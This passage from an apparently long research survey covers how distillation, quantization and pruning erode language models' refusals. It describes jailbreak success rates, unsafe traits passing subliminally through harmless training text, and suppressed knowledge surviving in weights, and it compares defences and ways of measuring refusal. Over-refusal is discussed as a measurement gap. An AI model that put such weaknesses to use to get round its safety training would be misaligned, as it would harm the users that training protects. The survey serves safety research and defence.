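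Leaving out the template during training also protects less than the table suggests. When the researchers also left it out during testing, the students trained this way did worse than the original models on SORRY-Bench, by 12.7 points for Qwen, 15.5 for Llama and 21.1 for Gemma. A user who controls the prompt format could exploit this.

Distillation with the template rotated the students' refusal direction much further than quantization does. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama, and in Gemma the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction shrank by more than half. Without the template, the cosine similarity stayed at 0.97 or above, but Llama's attack success rate still more than doubled, even though its gap widened slightly. As in Kadadekar's quantized models, an intact refusal direction did not guarantee refusals.

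Adding refusals to the training texts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages. o1-mini itself gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but all three models gave them more often after training than before. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, Qwen3 8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama 3 8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%, although the last change was not statistically significant.

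An automatic judge classed 33% of the teacher's safe answers as borderline rather than simple refusals, for example careful discussions of violent history or role-plays that the teacher steered somewhere harmless. A student might learn from these to engage with a sensitive request without learning how to keep the answer safe. When the researchers removed the borderline examples, the damage to safety shrank, and two of the models became safer than before training. This supports their explanation, although some damage may also come from overwriting in general, since the students got worse at school mathematics too.

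Shortening a model's reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a training method called L1, which they class as distillation although it relies on reinforcement learning. In Qwen3 8B, L1 lowered the share of safe responses on HarmBench from 68.8% to about 58%, while accuracy on a multilingual test rose by one to two points. Telling the original model to be concise lowered the share of safe responses to 63.0% without any retraining, so part of L1's effect may come from shorter reasoning rather than from a change in what the model has learned. L1 changed safety by less than two points in two other models, but those were much less safe to begin with.

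### Whether refusal is too hard for a small model

A small student can't match its teacher everywhere, and the loss gives it little reason to spend capacity on rare requests. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is harmful and every answer has 100 tokens. The models disagree only on the first token of a refusal, where the teacher refuses 95% of the time and the student 0.1%. The loss at that token is about 6.4, as calculated earlier, but averaged over all the training tokens it is

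6.4 / (100 × 1,000) = 0.000064

If the rest of the text contributes an average loss of 0.1, the student would gain more from improving on that text by a tenth of a percent than from learning to refuse. It might therefore not learn to refuse even if it has the capacity. These numbers are invented, but they show why whether a student copies refusal depends on the mixture of texts as well as on the student's size.

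Being small does little by itself to stop a model from refusing plain harmful requests. Dhoka and colleagues' models had fewer than two billion parameters and refused most unsafe prompts before pruning. Gemma 2 2B started out more resistant to multilingual jailbreaks than Llama 3 8B. Larger students can also lose safety. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on bigger models, harmful answers rose by 8.4 points in Llama 2 13B, 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 in Qwen3 14B.

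A teacher's judgement about difficult requests may be harder for small students to copy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a method in which the teacher, a reasoning model, reads a safety policy, reasons through a request and answers it. The student then trains on the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. The researchers combined seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

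Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Contrary to an earlier study, the gap between teacher and student did not grow steadily with the teacher's size. This is evidence against the explanation that a big model's reasoning is too complex for a small one to learn. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, it lost between 48% and 57% of its general usefulness.

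The students could often produce a safe answer to the prompts they failed on. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each prompt and found that, in many of the failures, more than half were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before this training, judging by both its token probabilities and its activations. When the researchers picked the one answer of eight whose activations were least like the original student's, attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

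This is evidence against a shortage of capacity. The student had learned the safer behaviour, but its old behaviour still competed with it, which is the reverse of the overwriting that Budathoki and colleagues found. The evidence about the cause is only a correlation, though. Careful reasoning followed by a refusal is unlike a chat model's usual answer, so safe answers might differ more from the old model's even if the old behaviour doesn't cause the unsafe ones. The selection also lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

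To test directly whether limited capacity keeps small students from learning to refuse, researchers could train students of several sizes from the same kind of starting weights, on identical texts with a fixed share of harmful requests. If refusal still lagged behind general quality in the smallest students after much longer training, size would be the likely reason.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

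In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can learn traits its training texts do not show, an exception to the assumption behind all these losses. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves owls, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They filter the lists and fine-tune a student on them. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

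Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared starting weights, and a simplified version of their argument takes only two lines. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and acquiring a trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d, where J records how fast each output changes with each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

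Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is a positive step size. The movement along d is proportional to

dᵀΔ = η · ‖J·d‖²

which can never be negative. Each step therefore takes the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. The argument breaks down when the two models start from different weights, because the difference between them is then no longer small.

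Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much it matters that teacher and student share a starting point, mainly in models with 160 million parameters. They counted a transfer as real when a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs in which teacher and student came from the same model, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, and the median rise was 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but the effect is usually tiny.

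Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the trait passes from teacher to student mostly as a single direction in the activations. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations along one direction, and fine-tuning produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. The same direction has side effects on the teacher's numbers that differ between models, which would explain why a direction from one model did little to predict another model's numbers.

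A student can also pick up abilities this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built from the same model as the teacher counted letters better after training on those answers, though still far worse than the teacher. A student built from a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

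Since refusal also depends largely on one direction, it should be able to pass from teacher to student in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered two teacher models away from refusing while the teachers answered 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained students, which were copies of the original models, on those answers and tested both teachers and students on 100 harmful requests.

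| Steering strength | Llama 2 7B: teacher → student (% harmful) | Qwen 2.5 7B: teacher → student (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 → 2 | 4 → 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 → 1 | 23 → 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 → 5 | 59 → 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 → 25 | 83 → 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 → 33 | 92 → 60 |

To estimate how much of the teacher's loss of safety the student took on, the researchers divided the student's rise over its control by the teacher's rise. At the strongest setting, the result was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 61% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Llama's students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen's became less safe at much weaker settings. A developer who checked only the training texts for harmful content would have found nothing wrong.

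The effect may be partly visible in the teacher's harmless answers. A teacher steered away from refusing might also leave warnings out of them, and a student could learn from the omission. At the strongest setting, steering also damaged Llama's writing, and 19% of its answers to the harmful test requests were degenerate. König and colleagues say that steering in random directions would help show whether the refusal direction is responsible.

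Distillation also passes on a teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and text models and compared distilled students with controls that had no teacher. The students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Where the increase was substantial, agreement with the teacher rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right.

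Part of that difference may be because one figure has more room to rise than the other. If a control already agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers, distillation can add at most 5 points, but if it agrees with half of the wrong ones, distillation can add up to 50. Even so, the result means a student may share more of its teacher's particular errors than the student's accuracy suggests. In a chat model, those errors could include the jailbreaks that work on the teacher.

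### Abilities that stay behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability the teacher still has. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. They used unlearning to suppress its Korean, then trained a student with random starting weights to match its outputs. To test whether the ability remained, they fine-tuned both models on Korean text. The unlearned model quickly recovered its Korean, while the student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

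A second experiment isolates the effect of the starting weights. The researchers trained two students to copy a teacher that had never learned Korean, until their outputs were nearly the same as the teacher's. One student started from random weights and the other from the bilingual model. The random student learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The bilingual one relearned it fast, so its weights still held an ability that no longer appeared in its outputs.

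Lee and colleagues also tried starting points in between. They mixed the unlearned model's weights with random noise,

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is the noise, β sets its size and α runs from 0 (a plain copy) to 1 (only noise), and then distilled the unlearned model into the result. A larger α made the suppressed ability harder to recover but required more training. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

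These results, in which distillation transfers less than the teacher contains, fit with subliminal learning, in which it transfers more than the training texts show. The loss compares outputs, not weights. A fresh student can produce the same outputs in many ways, and training doesn't push it toward one that includes an ability the teacher doesn't use. A student that starts from the teacher's own starting weights can more easily match the outputs by making the same change the teacher made, which brings that change's other effects along.

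For refusal, this means a fresh student has to build its own mechanism from the refusals in its training texts, and has little to build from if there are none. A student that shares weights with its teacher may inherit changes to refusal through harmless text, but sharing weights doesn't guarantee that safety survives. The Minitron models and Low-Rank Clone started from their teachers' weights, and all three still lost safety.

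König and colleagues showed only that damaged refusal can pass to a student through harmless answers, not whether intact refusal can too. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model on harmless answers from its own chat version and another copy on harmless answers from an unrelated chat model. If only the first copy began to refuse harmful requests, developers could pass on some safety through harmless answers alone.

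Lee and colleagues' finding also makes it harder to judge a distilled model by its refusal rate. If a teacher's training has suppressed dangerous knowledge, a newly initialized student may never acquire it. That student could refuse less often than its teacher and still be less able to help with a harmful request. A student that starts from the teacher's weights may keep the suppressed knowledge even if it refuses as often as the teacher, and fine-tuning could bring that knowledge back.

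## Whether selecting for safety works better

If label-free scores can miss what safety depends on, a developer could add information about safety to the calibration text, the importance score, the loss or a repair step after compression. The simplest option is to put harmful requests and refusals in the calibration text, because the method itself stays the same. A more elaborate method should do better than that, and should also work on harms and languages that its selection data did not cover, without making the model refuse harmless requests.

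### Safety text in the calibration data

The cleanest evidence for this option is still Chhabra and Khalili's comparison, in which models pruned with Wanda kept more of their resistance to attacks when the calibration text consisted of harmful requests and refusals. However, they used safety text alone. A developer would normally mix it with general text, and would have to find out how much safety text is needed to change which weights Wanda keeps.

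*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) tested calibration on safety text with models that an attacker had prepared to become harmful when pruned. Calibrating on jailbreaks paired with refusals made the models pruned with SparseGPT much less harmful, but it reduced some general ability and did not reliably stop the attack. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) applied the same idea to truthfulness, calibrating on a mix of C4 and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

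When a compression method trains the model on text, the answers in that text matter a great deal. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 2 7B Chat to 4 bits with three methods that also fine-tune the model. With ten ordinary conversations as training text, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to between 17% and 42%. With ten harmful requests and compliant answers, it rose to between 71% and 85%. Text chosen to preserve safety therefore has to show refusals. Wanda does not train the model to imitate its calibration text, so a few bad examples should do less damage.

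### Keeping chosen weights precise

A quantization method can store the weights that matter most for safety at full precision. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight θ as follows:

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight over 128 examples. I_safe uses harmful requests from AdvBench, and I_gen uses ordinary instructions. Subtracting I_gen, with β normally set to 1, lowers the score of weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. The researchers add a similar score for social bias, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and use AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits.

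They tested three models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers from the original model, the model with plain AWQ, and the model with AWQ and protected weights, in that order.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 → 80.6 → 90.3 | 15.2 → 9.6 → 66.1 | 31.9 → 24.7 → 89.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.9 → 93.7 → 92.5 | 50.9 → 45.3 → 54.5 | 57.1 → 56.0 → 62.4 |
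| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1 → 87.7 → 88.6 | 81.3 → 80.2 → 90.1 | 81.4 → 77.6 → 89.1 |

Plain AWQ reduced safety in Korean and Arabic in all three models, and protecting the selected weights raised it above its level before quantization. AdvBench, the data used to select those weights, is in English, so the benefit carried over to other languages.

Preserving the original model's behaviour cannot explain the Llama results. The original answered safely in Korean only 15.2% of the time, while the protected model did so 66.1% of the time. Random rounding errors are too small to explain a rise of about 50 points, since they shifted behaviour by only several points in Kaya's experiments. The protected model may simply refuse far more requests in Korean and Arabic, but Al Hakim and colleagues did not test harmless requests in either language. They did test general usefulness in English, where the protected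 Llama model did better than the original.

Protection also uses up most of the memory that quantization was meant to save. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits

With 60% of the weights protected, an eight-billion-weight model takes up 11.2 gigabytes, not counting the record of which weights are protected. The same model takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and 8 at 8 bits, and in the same study ordinary 8-bit quantization usually stayed close to the original model. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that level, Llama still gave fewer harmful answers than the original on two English tests, but its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by 2.7 points. The Korean and Arabic results are only for 60% protection.

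It is also unclear how much the choice of weights matters. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score with SNIP, which Chen and colleagues had used for the same purpose. With 20% of the weights protected, SNIP did better on one English test (3.4% harmful answers against 4.8%) and worse on the other (9.3% against 6.7%, or 28 requests against 20). Plain AWQ had not made Llama less safe on either test, so these gains don't show that protecting weights restores lost safety. In a control experiment, protecting the weights most important for general ability made the model more biased than plain AWQ did, but the experiment did not test safety. Protecting a random 60% of the weights would also have been a useful comparison.

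Chen and colleagues had tested a similar design, using SNIP to choose which weights of Llama 2 to keep at 16 bits. Their attack varied how randomly the model picks its next token. Averaged over six settings, it succeeded 24.6% of the time on the original model, 36.4% after 4-bit AWQ, and 25.0% when the chosen weights were protected. Unlike in the Korean results, protection seems to have preserved the original model's safety. But their method also selects 60% of the weights by default, so it has the same memory problem. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes keeping only safety neurons at higher precision, which could use less memory.

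### Choosing weights for each request

Pruning can also depend on the request. Probe Pruning, which has no safety signal, sends a small part of the input through a few layers and uses the resulting activations to choose which input channels to skip. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for harmful prompts.

They first record how active each channel is on harmful and on harmless prompts, and scale each record so that it adds up to 1. This gives two distributions, q_harmful and q_harmless. A new input produces a distribution p of its own, and the method treats the input as harmful when

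KL(p‖q_harmless) − KL(p‖q_harmful) ≥ margin

The condition holds when the input looks more like the harmful prompts. (The inequality printed in the paper has its terms reversed, but the paper's diagram matches this version.) The method then keeps the 30% of all channels that are most active on harmful prompts and chooses the other channels to keep by the usual score. It prunes the same number of channels whether or not the condition holds.

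With 30% of channels pruned, the method raised refusal rates on jailbreak prompts from 38% to 57% in Llama 2 7B, from 38% to 43% in Gemma 3 12B and from 27% to 37% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Patel and colleagues do not give the unpruned models' refusal rates alongside these, so it is unclear how much of the loss the method recovered. The pruned models also made the same decision as the originals to refuse or answer more often, with agreement rising from 62% to 74% in Llama and from 82% to 86% in Qwen. This suggests that the method does more than make models refuse more prompts of every kind. The paper's text and table give somewhat different figures for Llama, but both show an increase.

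The recorded prompts and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them. The two sets contained different prompts but were similar in style, so a new kind of attack might not trigger the check. A channel that is active on harmful prompts may also, like weight A, be helping the model comply.

The method reduces computation but not storage, because any channel might be needed for the next input. Patel and colleagues also processed prompts in batches of 20 and pooled activity across each batch. In a real service, one harmful request among 19 ordinary ones might not change the pooled activity enough to trigger the check.

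### Restoring pruned weights

Another approach is to prune as usual and then put back a few weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They almost switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the model's response to harmful requests changed. Within the heads that mattered most, they looked for pruned weights that ranked high for safety and only just missed the cut for general use:

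restored = (top q% for safety ∩ top p_max% for general use) − top p% for general use

Here p is the share of weights that pruning keeps, and p_max is slightly larger. The second condition excludes weights that are useful only for safety, because the researchers expected that restoring them would harm general ability.

The researchers pruned half of each model's weights. The table gives average attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests that they had not used to select weights.

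| Model and pruning method | Original (%) | Pruned (%) | After restoring weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SNIP | 1.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Wanda | 1.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SparseGPT | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, Wanda | 6.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, Wanda | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, Wanda | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

The repair restored only about 2 to 180 of every million weights that pruning removed. In Qwen2.5-VL pruned with Wanda, restoring roughly 7,000 weights recovered 27% of the lost safety. This is some of the best evidence that label-free pruning removes particular weights that safety depends on. In most models, though, the repair recovered between 15% and 49% of the lost safety, which is also evidence that losing these weights doesn't account for most of the damage.

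General ability usually changed by less than half a point, although Llama 3.2 Vision lost nearly two points. Li and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Their results also suggest that changing the pruning method could be a simpler remedy. Pruning Qwen2.5-VL with SparseGPT instead of Wanda lowered the attack success rate from 14.5% to 3.1% without using any safety signal, with a loss of 1.3 points in general ability. Restoring weights after pruning with Wanda lowered the attack success rate only to 11.0%.

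### A safety signal from ordinary text

Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), the method from Wee and colleagues mentioned earlier, needs no safety text because it compares the safety-trained model with its pretrained base. Developers of open models often publish both.

CAQ builds on OSTQuant, a method that transforms each layer before rounding it:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

The table T and its inverse cancel out, so the layer's output stays the same until rounding. But T spreads large values out, which changes where the rounding errors fall. Most methods of this kind use rotations. Ordinary OSTQuant learns a T that keeps the quantized model's predictions close to the original's, whereas CAQ uses the loss

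L = KL(p_FT‖p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT‖p_Q)

p_FT, p_PT and p_Q are the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained (fine-tuned) model, the pretrained model and the quantized model. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the safety-trained one, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained one. Each term covers only 500 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The first covers the tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely. The second covers those on which the two reference models differ most, where later training had its largest effect. The researchers set α to 0.75.

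To see what the second term does, suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The pretrained model refuses with probability 0.4 and the safety-trained model with probability 0.8.

| Quantized model refuses with probability | First term | Second term, before multiplying by α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
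| 0.95 | 0.14 | 1.14 | −0.72 |

The loss penalizes drift back toward the pretrained model, as intended. But it keeps falling after the quantized model has matched the safety-trained one, so it rewards refusing more often than the safety-trained model does. Wee and colleagues argue that the unfiltered loss with α = 1 is lowest when the two models match exactly, but in the example it falls from −0.38 at a probability of 0.80 to −1.01 at 0.95. This overshoot may explain why perplexity reached 69,031 when they used the whole vocabulary and α = 1. With the filter, it stayed at 8.43.

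These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, calibrated on Wikipedia text. Both weights and activations were stored in 4 bits, which is harder than rounding weights alone.

| Version | Perplexity | General tasks (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16 bits | 6.14 | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Safety-trained, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
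| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

OSTQuant, the best ordinary method, lost 5.1 points of safety, and CAQ recovered about half of that. The comparison is fair because both methods use the same transformations and calibration text. A method can therefore preserve some safety without using labels. However, the signal isn't specific to safety, because later training also changes a model's style and how it follows instructions. On Wikipedia text, most of the difference that training makes may have nothing to do with harm.

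Wee and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that perplexity and safety are decoupled under quantization. Among the four rotation-based methods they compare with CAQ, safety is always higher where perplexity is lower, and the same is true of the three tested on Qwen2 7B. A developer who chose the one with the lowest perplexity would also have chosen the safest. CAQ is an exception because it is safer than OSTQuant despite having slightly higher perplexity, so a method designed for something other than fidelity can improve safety without lowering perplexity.

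The 2.6-point gain may also overstate the method's benefit. The gain was 0.8 points in Llama 2 7B and 0.3 in Qwen2 7B, and in both models CAQ did slightly worse than OSTQuant on general tasks. In Llama 3.1, the safety score was 57.0 when the second term covered 5 tokens, 58.4 with 10, 57.4 with 50 and 60.1 with 500. The score also varied unevenly with α, between 58.1 and 60.1. The researchers compared these settings on SafetyBench and reported the best one, which probably makes the method look better than it is, although every value of α they tried beat OSTQuant. Questions about privacy and property account for over 40% of the gain if the seven categories are weighted equally.

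SafetyBench also doesn't test refusal. It consists of multiple-choice questions on topics such as health, crime and offensive language. A model could score well and still fulfil harmful requests, or score badly and still refuse them. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, GPTQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the rate of harmful answers to requests that models should refuse rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Wee and colleagues tested refusal in only one model, Qwen2 7B, where CAQ had the best AdvBench result of the methods compared. They didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because the loss rewards overshooting.

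Quantizing Llama 2 7B with CAQ took 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower.

### Repair by further training

Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization, by training it to prefer the original's answers. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method labels the original's answer y_w as better and the quantized model's answer y_l as worse. It then minimizes a standard preference loss:

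L = −average of log σ(β · [log(Q(y_w)/Q₀(y_w)) − log(Q(y_l)/Q₀(y_l))])

Q₀ is the quantized model before repair, and Q is the model during repair. Q(y) is the probability Q assigns to answer y, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the model makes the original model's answers more likely relative to its own earlier answers. The method updates only the weights with the highest SNIP scores and rounds the updates to the same low precision.

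Q-resafe can use ordinary conversations as prompts. Its signal is then much like CAQ's, because neither marks which answers concern safety. Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that Q-resafe updates in a 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat. The last column gives a score out of 10 for general conversation, on which the original model got 6.65.

| Weights updated | Attack success (%) | GPU hours | Conversation score |
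|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair clearly works on these requests, which came from AdvBench and not from the training prompts. But selecting weights did not help safety or quality. Chen and colleagues wanted to leave most weights alone to protect general ability, yet updating all of them gave the best conversation score and the fewest successful attacks. In a second comparison, on two quantized models, attack success rates were 1.5% and 2.4% after ordinary preference training on all weights, and 1.6% and 2.4% after Q-resafe. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours for each model, compared with 9.6 and 3.8 for ordinary preference training. So the safety here comes from the training, and selecting weights only reduces the GPU time it takes.

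Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair refusals that later fine-tuning has weakened. Tan and colleagues take the original chat model and train a simple linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests. When they quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they choose the scaling and clipping of each layer to minimize

(1 − y) · ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y · λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b)))

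Here h is an activation, ĥ is its quantized version, w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, λ balances the two parts, and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. For harmless requests, the loss keeps the layer's output unchanged. For harmful ones, it pushes the activation further into the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would have refused.

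After three models were fine-tuned on instructions of which 10% were harmful, Q-realign lowered the rate of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama 2 7B, from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In all three it did better than the other defences tested, which left the models unquantized. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Since 8-bit quantization alone usually changes refusal very little, the added safety term probably caused most of the improvement.

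The method took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it runs on a consumer graphics card. The results show that choosing the right quantization settings can be enough to restore refusals. But fine-tuning had weakened those refusals, so the results do not show that the method prevents losses caused by quantization. The loss function also does not address harmless requests that look harmful, and Tan and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the model refuses such requests.

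### How the methods compare

The main results for each method are below. They are not comparable because the models, tests and starting points differ.

| Method | Result, without → with the safety signal | Tested on | Over-refusal measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety text with Wanda | Llama 2 attacks: 24% → 13% | English requests with an added string | No | Safety text; possible loss of ability |
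| Critical Weight Protection | Llama 3.1 safe answers in Korean: 9.6% → 66.1% | New requests in three languages | No | 11.2 bits per weight on average |
| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning | Llama 2 refusals: 38% → 57% | New prompts from the same collection | Indirectly | All weights stay in storage |
| Hierarchical Safety Realignment | Qwen2.5-VL attacks: 14.5% → 11.0% | Two other sets of harmful inputs | No | A few thousand restored weights |
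| CAQ | Llama 3.1 SafetyBench: 57.5% → 60.1% | Multiple-choice questions; AdvBench for one model | No | About 4 extra minutes; needs the pretrained model |
| Q-resafe | Llama 2 attacks: 42.2% → 1.8% | AdvBench, after training on ordinary prompts | No | 1.2 GPU hours |
| Q-realign | Fine-tuned Llama 2 harmful answers: 44.2% → 8.7% | AdvBench | No | 1.4 GPU hours; 0.5 to 2.3 points of accuracy |

The main comparisons in the studies of the more elaborate methods all leave out a simple alternative, which is to keep the same compression method and add harmful requests and refusals to its calibration text. These studies therefore show that a safety signal can help, but not that it has to enter through a special score or loss. The closest test is Q-resafe's comparison with ordinary preference training, where the special selection made no difference to safety.

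The lack of over-refusal tests is just as serious. Si and colleagues measured over-refusal for two rival safety methods on Mistral 7B. Both eliminated unsafe answers, which would have earned them a perfect score on a test of unsafe answers alone, but one refused every harmless test request and the other refused 59.7% of them. Si and colleagues' own pruning method roughly doubled over-refusal in the same model.

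For now, the choice of ordinary compression method seems to matter at least as much as these additions. Switching from DuQuant to OSTQuant raised Llama 3.1's SafetyBench score by 5.9 points, more than twice what CAQ added, and switching from Wanda to SparseGPT prevented far more attacks on Qwen2.5-VL than restoring weights did. Before trying anything more complicated, a developer could test several ordinary methods for refusal and over-refusal, then add safety text to the calibration sample of the best one.

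## How to tell whether a compressed model has lost safety

Studies disagree partly because researchers count refusals differently. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10. After compression, it refuses 70, answers the same 10 and writes gibberish for the remaining 20. A test that looks for stock refusal phrases would count the gibberish as successful attacks, so the attack success rate would rise from 10% to 30%. A classifier that looks for harmful content would find 10% both times. Neither result would show that a fifth of the compressed model's responses are useless.

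### Phrase matching and judge models

Phrase matching misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it can count an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. A judge model is another language model that reads the request and the answer, then classifies the answer as a refusal or not. Kadadekar used both methods, and the refusal rates they produced for the Q4_K_M version of Mistral 7B differed by 65 percentage points.

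Chimeraforge, a research project that runs on consumer hardware, describes what appear to be the same experiments. Its *Technical Report 134 v3* subtracts the phrase matcher's rate from the judge's, so a large positive gap like Mistral's means the phrase matcher missed many refusals. Its *Technical Report 137* gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.147 between phrase matching and another judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

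A phrase matcher can still measure the change in refusals correctly if it misses the same ones before and after compression, but it may not if compression changes their wording. Kadadekar found that refusals opened in more varied ways where refusal rates fell, so some of the apparent losses could be refusals that the phrase matcher no longer recognized. This could also make Kadadekar's index of wording changes look better at predicting lost refusals than it is.

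The language models that judge answers also make mistakes. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers, and it agreed with the first judge on 91.1% of answers to plain harmful requests and 86.1% of answers to jailbreaks. It was stricter about harmful content that came with disclaimers. None of the ten dangerous or nearly dangerous models changed category, so those classifications are less likely to be the result of one judge's quirks. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar had no human labels to compare them with.

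Kaya labelled 800 answers by hand without seeing which version of a model had written each one. For Qwen 2.5 3B, with the opening of each answer forced, the judge found harm in 21.1% of answers and Kaya in 38.3%. Answers were cut off at 128 tokens, many of them soon after the model began to comply. The judge tended to count an answer as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya also counted answers that had clearly begun to provide it.

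This difference affected the main result. 4-bit quantization raised harmful continuations by 6.2 points by the judge's count, 11.0 points by that of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 19.4 points by Kaya's labels. All three measures showed that the model became less safe, but the largest estimate was about three times the smallest. Kaya's estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, and depends on one person's judgement.

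### Incoherent answers

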